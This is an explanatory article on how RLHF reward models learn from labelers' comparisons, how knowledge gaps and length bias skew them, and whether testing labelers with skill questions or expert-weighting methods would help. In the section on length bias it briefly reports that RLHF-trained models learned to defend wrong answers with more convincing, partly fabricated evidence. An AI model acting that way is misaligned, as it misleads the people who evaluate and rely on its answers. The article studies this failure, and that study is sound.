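# Testing labelers' skill to weight human feedback in RLHF

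## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can usually recognise one. The people who judge are called labelers, and many are paid contractors. Their knowledge varies widely, so a good judge of a cover letter may not know whether a dosage is right. One proposal is to test labelers' knowledge with separate questions and give experts' judgements more weight on difficult material. Whether that would help depends on how standard training uses judgements.

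The method took its present form in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on contractors' choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Contractors took three to five seconds per choice on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Anyone can judge a backflip by watching it, but language models are asked some questions whose answers a labeler can't judge just by reading them.

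Training for those models has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the version that others copied.

1. People compare answers. A labeler sees a query, which is one prompt with two answers, and picks the better answer. That choice is a comparison. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors in fact ranked four to nine answers at a time, and every ranking yielded a comparison for each pair in it, so between 6 and 36.
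2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced, so that it produces a single number for each answer.
3. The AI model trains against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the AI model towards whatever scores well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

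Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for her cholesterol, and her doctor has just prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic. She asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. Answer A is short and correct. It says no, because the antibiotic can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood enough to damage muscle, and tells her to call her doctor or pharmacist first. Answer B spends five confident paragraphs on how statins act in the liver and antibiotics act on bacteria, and wrongly concludes that the two drugs cannot interfere. A pharmacist and several lay users compare the answers.

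### From choices to scores

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from a simple idea. Give each item a positive strength p, and let A beat B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

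P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is σ(2), or about 88%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and no gap gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score would not change them.

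Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that labelers really made. The standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all comparisons,

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeler chose, y_l the answer the labeler rejected, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for answer y to that prompt. Suppose the scores currently favour A by 2. A labeler who picks A adds a loss of 0.13, and one who picks B adds 2.13. The strength with which each comparison pulls on the scores equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to that choice: 0.12 for the labeler who picked A, 0.88 for the one who picked B. A surprising comparison therefore pulls about seven times as hard as an expected one, whoever made it.

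When many labelers vote on one query, the opposing updates from their votes cancel once the gap between the two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the vote. If 70% of labelers choose answer B, which is wrong, the reward model learns to score B higher than the correct answer by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

### One labeler for everyone

This loss does not record who made the comparison. The pharmacist's choice and a lay user's choice enter it in the same format, as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The theory behind the loss doesn't distinguish between labelers either. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present the usual formalism, which has a single human with a single reward function, and then list the ways it fails to match reality. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024),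 in *RLHF Deciphered*, likewise find that RLHF assumes one human reward function behind the feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with the textbook, call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback, meaning that the same probability model applies whoever supplies the label.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for labeler error by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the gap in reward. They used the same 10% for every person and every pair of clips. OpenAI dealt with missing knowledge outside the loss, by generally telling labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which relies on labelers to notice what they do not know. It also screened its contractors, but for sensitivity to different groups' preferences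 and skill at spotting harmful text. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so there was usually no second label that could have exposed a mistake.

The simplest way to let labelers differ is to give each of them a number. The rationality parameter β multiplies the reward difference inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(labeler j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j · (r(A) − r(B))).

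If the true reward gap is 2 in favour of A, a labeler with β = 1.5 picks A 95% of the time, one with β = 0.2 picks it 60% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks it half the time. Only the ratios between labelers' β values are meaningful, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. (Papers on RLHF often use β for the strength of the penalty in the third training step, which is unrelated.) The labelers' β values can be included in the loss in several ways.

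Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per person is crude, because the same labeler may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. The pharmacist, for example, may be guessing when the query concerns contract law. Also, under the formula, a labeler with a positive β chooses the better answer at least half the time, so no positive β fits the lay users who choose answer B, the worse one, 70% of the time on the drug query. A negative β would fit that query, but it would also have them usually choosing the worse answer on easy queries, which they actually judge well.

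### Why labelers disagree

β describes random error well, such as when the pharmacist misreads a line at the end of a long shift. Casper and colleagues list fading attention, lack of interest and shortage of time among the causes, and note that paying per example rewards cutting corners. A majority vote corrects most errors of this kind. If nine labelers judge a query independently and each has an 80% chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right 98% of the time.

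Many labelers can also share the same error. If nine lay users each have a 30% chance of picking answer A, the correct one, their majority is right only about one time in ten, and adding more users makes it less likely to be right. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) has the best recent measurement with real labelers. It analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which four of 227 labelers judged each query. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, labelers chose the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). The researchers then trained models on these judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant of RLHF that applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the AI model itself instead of using a separate reward model. Answers grew by 96 tokens (word fragments) in a small model, from a base of 289, and by 68 in a larger one.

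Some of those wins were surely deserved, since a longer answer is sometimes better, but developers cannot tell how many from the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove this by showing that adding a constant to the reward of every long answer, and subtracting it from every labeler's bias towards length, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons can therefore reveal how labelers' biases differ, but they cannot distinguish a shared bias from quality. For that, developers need other information, and one source the paper suggests is a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased.

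Labelers also disagree because they want different things. Suppose both answers about simvastatin were correct, but one was terse and the other explained the pharmacology. A labeler could prefer either one without making a mistake. There may be no better answer for the pharmacist to identify, so disagreement about taste or values needs separate treatment.

Random errors, shared misconceptions and differences in taste look alike in the comparison data. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every disagreement came from independent random errors, and all labelers were equally likely to make them, each labeler would pick the better answer about 84% of the time. At the same agreement rate, their judgement could be far worse if they shared misconceptions, or far better if their tastes differed.

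### How length can displace correctness

A labeler who cannot tell which answer is correct still has to choose one, and can still see how long each answer is, how confident it sounds and how neatly it is laid out. Suppose that all labelers, including the pharmacist, favor the longer answer by 0.85 on the reward scale. Correctness adds 3.8 for the pharmacist but nothing for lay users, who cannot judge it. On the drug query, the pharmacist then picks answer A, which is correct but shorter, with probability σ(3.8 − 0.85), about 95%, and each lay user picks it with probability σ(−0.85), about 30%.

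Suppose we pool comparisons from one pharmacist and nine lay users on many medical queries, where the correct answer is sometimes the shorter one and sometimes the longer one. A reward model that scores answers only on correctness and length would learn weights of about 0.22 for correctness and 0.77 for length. Correctness outweighs length by more than four to one in the pharmacist's choices, but length outweighs correctness by about three and a half to one in the reward model. This happens even though no labeler cares more about length than the pharmacist does, because all ten can see length but only the pharmacist can see the errors.

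The third training step enlarges the skew. Developers maximise the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the AI model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. At the exact optimum, a reward bonus of c for some feature multiplies the odds of an answer with that feature, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(c/τ). With c = 0.77 and τ = 0.1, that factor is about 2,200. Training may not reach that optimum, but an experiment by Ferrara and colleagues found a shift in the same direction. They simulated labelers with a moderate bias towards answers signed with a woman's name, and the small model they trained on those labels with DPO went from signing that way half the time to 96% of the time.

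Evidence from real labelers fits this account, though it does not isolate lack of knowledge as the cause. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the assertiveness of language model outputs and found that it skewed how often people perceived factual errors. They also found that overall preference scores under-represent factuality. According to the abstract of *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often put more weight on length or agreement with the user than on correctness, and a major reason is that labelers' feedback is unreliable, partly because of gaps in their knowledge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which human approval rose but correctness barely changed, as RLHF-trained models learned to defend incorrect answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated.

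The size of the length effect depends on the data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), differences in length explained about a third of a feedback-trained model's advantage over a supervised one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases to the data behind widely used reward models, where the features occur unevenly in chosen and rejected answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, finds that chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones and that length has a modest effect on the choice. Part of the contrast with MultiPref may come from which pairs were counted, since Ferrara and colleagues looked only at pairs with a marked difference in length.

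Not all current reward models still reward padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school mathematics, using correct answers of different lengths, and found that an older model favoured verbose answers while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise them. Correcting for a visible feature also has side effects. One length correction that Ferrara and colleagues tried, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting above the level that plain DPO had produced. A length penalty would lower the score of answer B, but it would also lower the score of a long answer that got the interaction right.

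## Meta-level feedback and the argument for skill questions

A length penalty changes how a reward model scores answers, but developers could instead find out more about the labelers. The pharmacist's training explains why she picks answer A on the simvastatin query, but the standard loss doesn't account for it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning data that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's training data. Labelers' differing tastes are also hidden context.

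A test could reveal some of that context. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) proposes testing labelers with separate questions. The survey reviews 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions.

### Three levels of feedback

One of the nine dimensions is the level of the feedback's content. The running example is a household robot that has to learn its owners' habits. An owner who rates one of the robot's actions from 1 to 5 gives instance-level feedback, which concerns a particular behaviour. If she says she likes the yellow tablecloth in summer, she gives feature-level feedback, which applies to many situations. If she warns that her eyesight is bad and she may confuse small objects, she gives meta-level feedback. This gives developers a reason to be careful with her ratings when small objects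 are involved, but it doesn't favour any action over another.

Metz and colleagues also put the distinction formally. Whatever the interface records is a measurement, and a translation algorithm turns it into something that reward learning can use:

intrinsic measurement → (target, reward value)

contextual measurement → C

The pharmacist's click on answer A is an intrinsic measurement. Its target is the pair of answers, and its value is that A beats B. Her score on a pharmacology quiz is a contextual measurement, so it is part of the context, C. C can also include how tired she is, what the interface showed her and what state the AI model was in. Because C has no target, a perfect quiz score cannot by itself raise the reward of answer A. It can only change how much her clicks count, or what the reward model infers from them.

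Under the framework, developers could use C to train separate reward models for different groups of users, or they could train one reward model that takes C as an extra input. With the second approach, they would have to choose a value for C whenever the reward model scores a new answer, since no labeler has judged that answer. For questions of fact, they would presumably choose "expert".

Some contextual measurements don't require a question. One of the framework's examples is thinking time, which may indicate what the labeler knows. It is ambiguous on its own, because the pharmacist may respond quickly when she recognises the interaction at once, but a contractor may also respond quickly because he hasn't read either answer.

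Meta-level feedback is the least developed of the three levels. Metz and colleagues call it an emerging technique. Their table lists 14 established types of feedback, limited to those with existing algorithms. It has columns for the instance and feature levels but none for the meta level.

Developers could also model more than a labeler's knowledge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. If developers knew that a lay user chose answer B because she thought antibiotics affect only bacteria, they could infer that she wanted a correct answer and mistook B for one. A low quiz score would only give them a reason to trust her less.

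### What the framework claims for skill questions

Metz and colleagues describe skill assessment questions in three sentences. These are additional questions, "not directly related to feedback", that assess labelers' domain knowledge. Developers use the results to calibrate how good they expect a labeler's feedback to be on certain difficult queries, where experts' feedback "should be rated higher than feedback from a lay user". Developers could collect this meta-level feedback before or during a session.

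This is a proposal that the framework does not test. Its source is *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a labeler's feedback should match their true preferences. The paper's abstract does not mention test questions.

Metz and colleagues also do not specify how much higher to rate the experts. On the simvastatin query, the pharmacist is right 95% of the time and each of the nine lay users is right 30% of the time. If all ten comparisons count equally, the correct answer gets 36.5% of the vote on average. It gets a majority only if the pharmacist's comparison counts more than four times as much as a lay user's. If the pharmacist's comparison counts nine times as much, the correct answer gets 62.5%.

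A weight that large makes the feedback less informative on queries where the expert has no advantage. Suppose the same ten people compare two cover letters, which lay users can judge as well as a pharmacist. If her comparison counts nine times, the ten comparisons are only about as informative as 3.6 equally weighted ones, because the result depends heavily on one person. This is a good reason to limit the extra weight to difficult queries, as the framework does.

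Developers could also avoid the problem by sending each query to someone qualified. The same framework recommends collecting feedback from domain experts on domain-specific tasks such as coding. If a developer can afford a pharmacist for every drug query, weights matter much less. Weights are more useful when experts are scarce, or when the developer has already collected comparisons from a mixed group.

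### Distinguishability queries

The framework's other example of a meta-level technique concerns the pair being judged. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, introduce the distinguishability query. A labeler sees two pairs of behaviours, indicates which pair is easier to tell apart, and then compares only the two behaviours in that pair. If a wider gap in reward makes a pair easier, then choosing the pair (A, B) over the pair (C, D) implies that

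|r(A) − r(B)| > |r(C) − r(D)|.

An ordinary comparison gives only the order of two items, but this one also gives information about how strongly the labeler prefers one to the other. It therefore fits awkwardly at the meta level, which in the framework covers only information that developers can't translate directly into reward.

Metz and colleagues suggest another use, which is to trust comparisons more when the pair is easy to distinguish, and to choose which pairs to show accordingly. But favouring easy pairs has a drawback. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, a 2021 theoretical paper, finds that recovering a person's preferences exactly requires observing decisions arbitrarily close to the point where that person is undecided. Those are probably the hardest decisions.

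Distinguishability queries also can't replace a test of knowledge, because a lay user may find the simvastatin query very easy and still choose the wrong answer.

### Other ways to check a labeler

Developers have several other ways to judge how far to trust a labeler, and it is easy to confuse them with skill questions.

| Check | Example | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
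| Skill assessment question | A quiz item on how the body breaks down statins | Knowledge of the domain | A labeler may know the facts but miss an error in an answer |
| Gold comparison | A query about two other drugs, for which doctors have already settled the better answer | Reliability on the task itself | A small set may not resemble the rest of the queries |
| Attention check | An instruction, buried in the text, to pick the answer on the left | Whether the labeler is reading | A careful lay user passes |
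| Self-reported expertise | "I am a pharmacist" | What the labeler claims to know | People exaggerate, and job titles are broad |
| Stated confidence | A slider set to 90% after a choice | How sure the labeler feels about one query | People can be confident in a misconception |
| Agreement with other labelers | Choosing the same answer as most of the group | Closeness to the majority | The majority may be wrong |

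Gold comparisons are the most direct check, because they use the same format as the real work. Metz and colleagues describe a similar method for measuring bias, in which developers compare a labeler's feedback with pre-labelled reference data, estimate the bias, and apply that estimate to new feedback. But someone has to establish the right choice for every reference item. Skill questions need an answer key too, though developers can often take one from an existing exam or textbook.

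The framework also recommends recording contextual factors such as labelers' expertise, background and familiarity with the task, and letting them express uncertainty with a slider or in words. These self-reports are also meta-level feedback, but they depend on labelers knowing what they don't know. Skill questions avoid this problem because developers mark the answers.

Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no answer key. *RE-PO* (2025) goes further than counting votes and infers labelers' reliability from their comparisons while training the model. On the simvastatin query, though, simple agreement with the majority would count against the pharmacist. Asking a labeler the same query twice has a similar weakness, because it measures consistency, and people with firm misconceptions also answer consistently.

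### Where a skill question ends and a gold comparison begins

The phrase "not directly related to feedback" means that the skill question is separate from the comparison. A labeler answering it isn't choosing between two AI answers for the reward model to learn from. The phrase doesn't mean that the question comes from a different domain. A question about French history would also be separate from the simvastatin query, but it would reveal very little about a labeler's knowledge of pharmacology.

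Some questions are harder to classify. Suppose a quiz asks whether clarithromycin can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood. This is a skill question, since it has a known answer and isn't a comparison, but it repeats the fact that the query depends on. That causes two problems. A labeler who sees it just before the query gets a hint about what to look for, so her comparison no longer shows how she would have judged without help. And developers who have the answer key already know that answer B is wrong, so they could use the query as a gold comparison or correct the label themselves.

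Skill questions are most useful when they let developers extrapolate from facts they have checked to facts they haven't. For example, asking why grapefruit juice can be a problem with some statins is better than asking a question that states the fact at issue. Both draw on the same knowledge of how the body breaks down drugs.

The format of a question also affects whether it counts as a skill question. If developers show a labeler a paragraph about blood thinners and ask her to find an error they planted in it, that is still a skill question, although it tests her ability to spot a mistake as well as her memory. If they add a correct paragraph and ask which of the two is better, the question becomes a gold comparison, even if they call it a quiz and give it before the session starts.

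### The five premises

The case for weighting labelers by their answers to skill questions rests on five premises.

1. **The test measures domain knowledge.** A high score has to come from knowing pharmacology, and not from looking up the answers or asking a chatbot.
2. **That knowledge predicts reliable comparisons.** Knowing that two drugs interact is not the same as noticing, late in a shift, that the fourth paragraph of a fluent answer denies it.
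3. **Developers can identify difficult queries.** Otherwise they will give the pharmacist extra weight on cover letters, or fail to give it to her on drugs.
4. **The training method uses the estimate correctly.** A quiz score of 80% does not mean that a labeler picks the better answer 80% of the time. The method also has to cope with lay users who are usually wrong about a query, and not merely noisy.
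5. **There is a better answer, and experts are more likely to see it.** If the two answers differ only in style, extra weight for the pharmacist would just train the model towards her taste in prose.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because researchers use "difficult" in different senses. The relevant sense here is how much domain knowledge a labeler needs to judge a query better than chance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead calls a pair difficult when its two answers have close scores. In one of its examples, both answers say the same statement about the video game Final Fantasy VI is true, so an expert on the game would have no advantage in choosing between them.

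Similarity also affects people differently than a lack of knowledge does. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot learning, asked people to compare pairs of behaviours after the researchers had fixed which one was correct. Participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. So they often recognised when they couldn't tell, and said so. The lay users on the simvastatin query have no such warning, because the two answers look nothing alike. A measure of difficulty based on similarity would classify that query as easy, so the pharmacist would get no extra weight on it.

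The fifth premise depends on why labelers disagree. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, find that most disagreements between labelers do not fit the assumption that disagreement is noise, and that standard reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous choice from the majority opinion among users who want different things. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, likewise object to training on contested pairs as if labelers had agreed on them. Neither paper rules out weighting by skill, since a query can have a correct answer and still divide people. But developers can't tell from disagreement alone which queries have a better answer for an expert to find.

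## Testing domain knowledge, and what the score predicts

Estimating what a labeler knows from a pharmacology quiz score requires accounting for guessing and for the quiz's difficulty. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing would still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing, and a score of 70% shows more knowledge on a hard quiz than on an easy one.

### From marks to ability

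Exam designers handle both problems with item response theory, a family of statistical models that puts people and questions on a single scale. A common version for multiple-choice tests is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a · (θ − b)).

Here θ is the labeler's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and c is the chance of getting the question right by guessing. The number a is how sharply the question separates labelers with ability above b from those below it. If a is 1 and c is 0, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, with the labeler's ability and the question's difficulty as the two scores being compared.

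Suppose the pharmacist and a lay user each answer 20 four-option questions of average difficulty (b = 0, a = 1, c = 0.25). She gets 17 right and he gets 8. Her raw score is 0.85, and solving the formula for her ability gives

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8, so θ = log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ +1.4.

His raw score of 0.40 gives a corrected score of 0.2 and an ability of about −1.4. The corrected score is roughly the share of answers a person knew, if they guessed the rest at random.

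People don't always guess at random. A lay user who believes that antibiotics affect only bacteria will pick whichever option fits that belief, and a quiz full of such options could push his score below 25%. The formula can't represent such a score because its lowest possible value is c, and a positive β has the same limitation. Developers should therefore look at which wrong answers a labeler chose as well as how many.

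Developers estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of many test takers, and these estimates matter most when labelers take different quizzes. On a harder question, with b = 1.4, the pharmacist's chance of a correct answer falls from 85% to about 62%, and the lay user's falls from 40% to 29%, close to the rate expected from guessing. A quiz made only of hard questions could separate a good pharmacist from an average one, but it would barely distinguish a lay user who knows a little from one who knows nothing.

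### How many questions are enough?

A 20-question quiz measures ability only roughly. If someone's true chance of a correct answer is p, the standard error of the raw score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Correcting for guessing and converting to log-odds each make the error larger.

| | Pharmacist | Lay user |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Standard error of raw score, 20 questions | 0.08 | 0.11 |
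| Standard error of raw score, 5 questions | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Ability | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Standard error of ability, 20 questions | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Standard error of ability, 5 questions | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Based on 20 questions, the two people's estimated abilities differ by 2.8, with a standard error of about 1.1. The quiz very probably ranks them correctly, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. About one in ten people who guessed every answer would score 8 or more, so the lay user may know no pharmacology.

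Five questions are too few for most purposes. The standard error of the difference rises to about 2.3, nearly as large as the difference itself. The pharmacist, with an 85% chance on each question, would also get all five right 44% of the time, and her estimated ability is then infinite. The lay user, with a 40% chance, would get at most one right about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing and gives no ability estimate.

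The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the group's average and pulls harder when the test is short:

estimate = m + w · (x − m), with w = v / (v + s²).

In this formula, x is the labeler's corrected score, s is its standard error, m is the group's average, and v is the variance of true scores within the group. Suppose the average is 0.4 and true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. After 20 questions, the pharmacist's 0.80 shrinks to 0.71 and the lay user's 0.20 rises to 0.27. With the precision of a five-question quiz, the estimates would be 0.59 and 0.34. The gap between the two labelers drops from 0.60 to 0.44 on the longer quiz and to 0.25 on the shorter one. A developer who skips this adjustment will give too much weight to labelers who were lucky.

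If the developer has checked the pharmacist's licence, it makes more sense to shrink her score towards the average for pharmacists than towards the average for all labelers. The developer then starts with an estimate based on her credential and adjusts it using her quiz score.

### One score for each domain

Shrinkage can't fix a quiz that mixes subjects. Suppose the developer adds 20 questions on contract law and the pharmacist gets 8 of them right. Her total is 25 out of 40, which gives a corrected score of 0.5 and an ability estimate of 0. A lawyer who gets 17 right on law and 8 on drugs gets the same estimate, and so does anyone with middling knowledge of both. These estimates would give the developer no reason to prefer any of them on the simvastatin query.

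General skill is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Correcting for guessing reduces these scores to 0.53 and 0.12. The researchers paid question writers bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong, so the gap on ordinary queries is probably smaller. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a bright labeler with a search engine can replace a pharmacist.

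Testing each domain separately takes time. Ten domains with 20 questions each make a 200-question exam, which takes more than three hours at a minute per question. Developers can shorten this by testing labelers only in the domains they claim to know and treating them as lay users in the rest. Deciding how narrow a domain should be is harder. A cardiologist and a dermatologist would both do well on a general medical quiz, even though only the cardiologist is likely to prescribe statins every week.

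### From knowing to judging

Even a perfect measure of knowledge would not settle how reliable a labeler's comparisons are. Suppose a labeler knows the deciding fact with probability k, and when she knows it, she notices the error in the bad answer with probability q. In all other cases she picks the better answer with probability g. Then

P(picks the better answer) = kq + (1 − kq) · g.

For queries like the simvastatin one, where the wrong answer is longer and sounds more confident, g is about 30%. If we use the corrected quiz scores for k and assume that labelers notice every error they know enough to spot, the pharmacist picks the better answer 86% of the time and the lay user 44%. If they notice only half of those errors, the figures fall to 58% and 37%. The pharmacist does better than this on the simvastatin query itself, because she knows that interaction.

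A multiple-choice quiz measures k but gives almost no information about q, because its questions are directly about the relevant fact. The most extensive evidence on whether scores on one task predict performance on another comes from outside AI.

### Cooke's classical model

Since the late 1980s, risk analysts have weighted experts by their answers to test questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed this method, called the classical model, for problems such as nuclear safety, where people must make decisions before data is available. Analysts have since used it on volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets.

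An analyst gives a panel of experts the questions that a client wants answered, along with seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does, or soon will. For one seed question in a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 ground beef samples that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

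The analyst then calculates two scores for each expert. Statistical accuracy measures whether the expert's ranges contain the truth as often as they should. If seven out of ten true values fall outside someone's 90% ranges, the expert is badly overconfident, because that would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about once in 110,000 times. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by claiming to know nothing. An expert's weight is proportional to

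statistical accuracy × information,

and it drops to zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the seed questions.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in all but one study, and its combined score was 3.4 times as high on average. This comparison gives weighting an advantage, because the panels were scored on the same seed questions that the analysts had used to tune the weights.

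For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the panels on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panels still did better in 26 of 33 studies, a result expected by chance about once in a thousand times. Their average advantage fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. In one study, labeled San Diego, the weighted panel did better on the questions that set its weights but worse on held-out questions, however they divided them.

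*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies, and weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 42 of them. The weighted panels won because their ranges were much narrower, not because they were better calibrated. On held-out questions, their average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

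### The dispute over the classical model

The advantage on new questions was in doubt for years. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. He removed seed questions one at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not significantly different from chance. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other, and weighting won 20 of 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke report that a later analysis, which removed one question at a time from 40 studies, found no significant difference.

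Cooke's objection to Clemen's method is a good one. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it a 20% chance. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expected heads, who then gets four times the other's weight. Their weighted forecast gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst grades it on the missing tail. The reverse happens when a head is removed. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing item, so the method penalises weighting even when the weights are right. The bias is largest when there are few questions.

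Cooke invented the classical model and helped write most of the work defending it here, so it matters that the data set behind that work is public. The strongest support for the model may be a test that doesn't involve weights. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts whose differences were pure noise. If the real experts also differed only by chance, their average statistical accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that the differences could still be noise in about a fifth of the panels, and that in the rest some experts really were better than others.

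### What seed questions tell us about skill questions

The seed questions come from the expert's own field and have the same format as the questions that matter, including the 90% ranges. For labelers, the closest equivalent is therefore gold comparisons, not quiz items. The classical model is good evidence that performance on a task predicts later performance on the same task, but much weaker evidence that knowing facts about statins predicts success at comparing answers.

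The benefits may also be smaller for labeling. Much of the classical model's advantage comes from narrower ranges, and a labeler who clicks on answer A doesn't give a range. The accuracy of experts' best estimates is a closer comparison. In the 2020 analysis, the usual method of averaging the experts' medians had errors 65% larger than those of performance-weighted panels, and 46% larger than those of panels that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, since the equal-weight panels' errors were only about 13% larger than those of the performance-weighted panels.

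The two settings also differ in how much damage one bad judge can do. According to Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, experts' errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that a few estimates are wildly wrong. One such estimate can ruin an average. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so no single lay user can do that much damage, and there is less to gain from giving the worst judges no weight. But lay users who share a misconception can outvote the pharmacist without any of them being an outlier.

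The studies also show that weights can be unstable when tests are short. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to the full weight. The cutoff makes this worse because a small change in score can exclude an expert completely. A developer using a 20-question quiz would do better with shrunken scores that change gradually.

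Credentials don't easily solve the problem. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies failed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level, even though all of them had passed vetting beforehand. But those studies compared experts with other experts, so a pharmacist's licence may still help distinguish her from a lay user.

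### Tests of forecasters and crowd workers

Forecasting tournaments come closer to the case of a separate knowledge test. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 geopolitical events over two years. They tested political knowledge separately from the forecasts, as a skill question is separate from comparisons, and found it among the best predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. How long people deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts also predicted accuracy, but a quiz taken in advance would not have measured either.

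The organisers of the same project chose their "superforecasters" based on their forecasts. Colson and Cooke point out that this effectively gave zero weight to 98% of the participants. Organisers who can score people on the real task have little reason to rely on a proxy.

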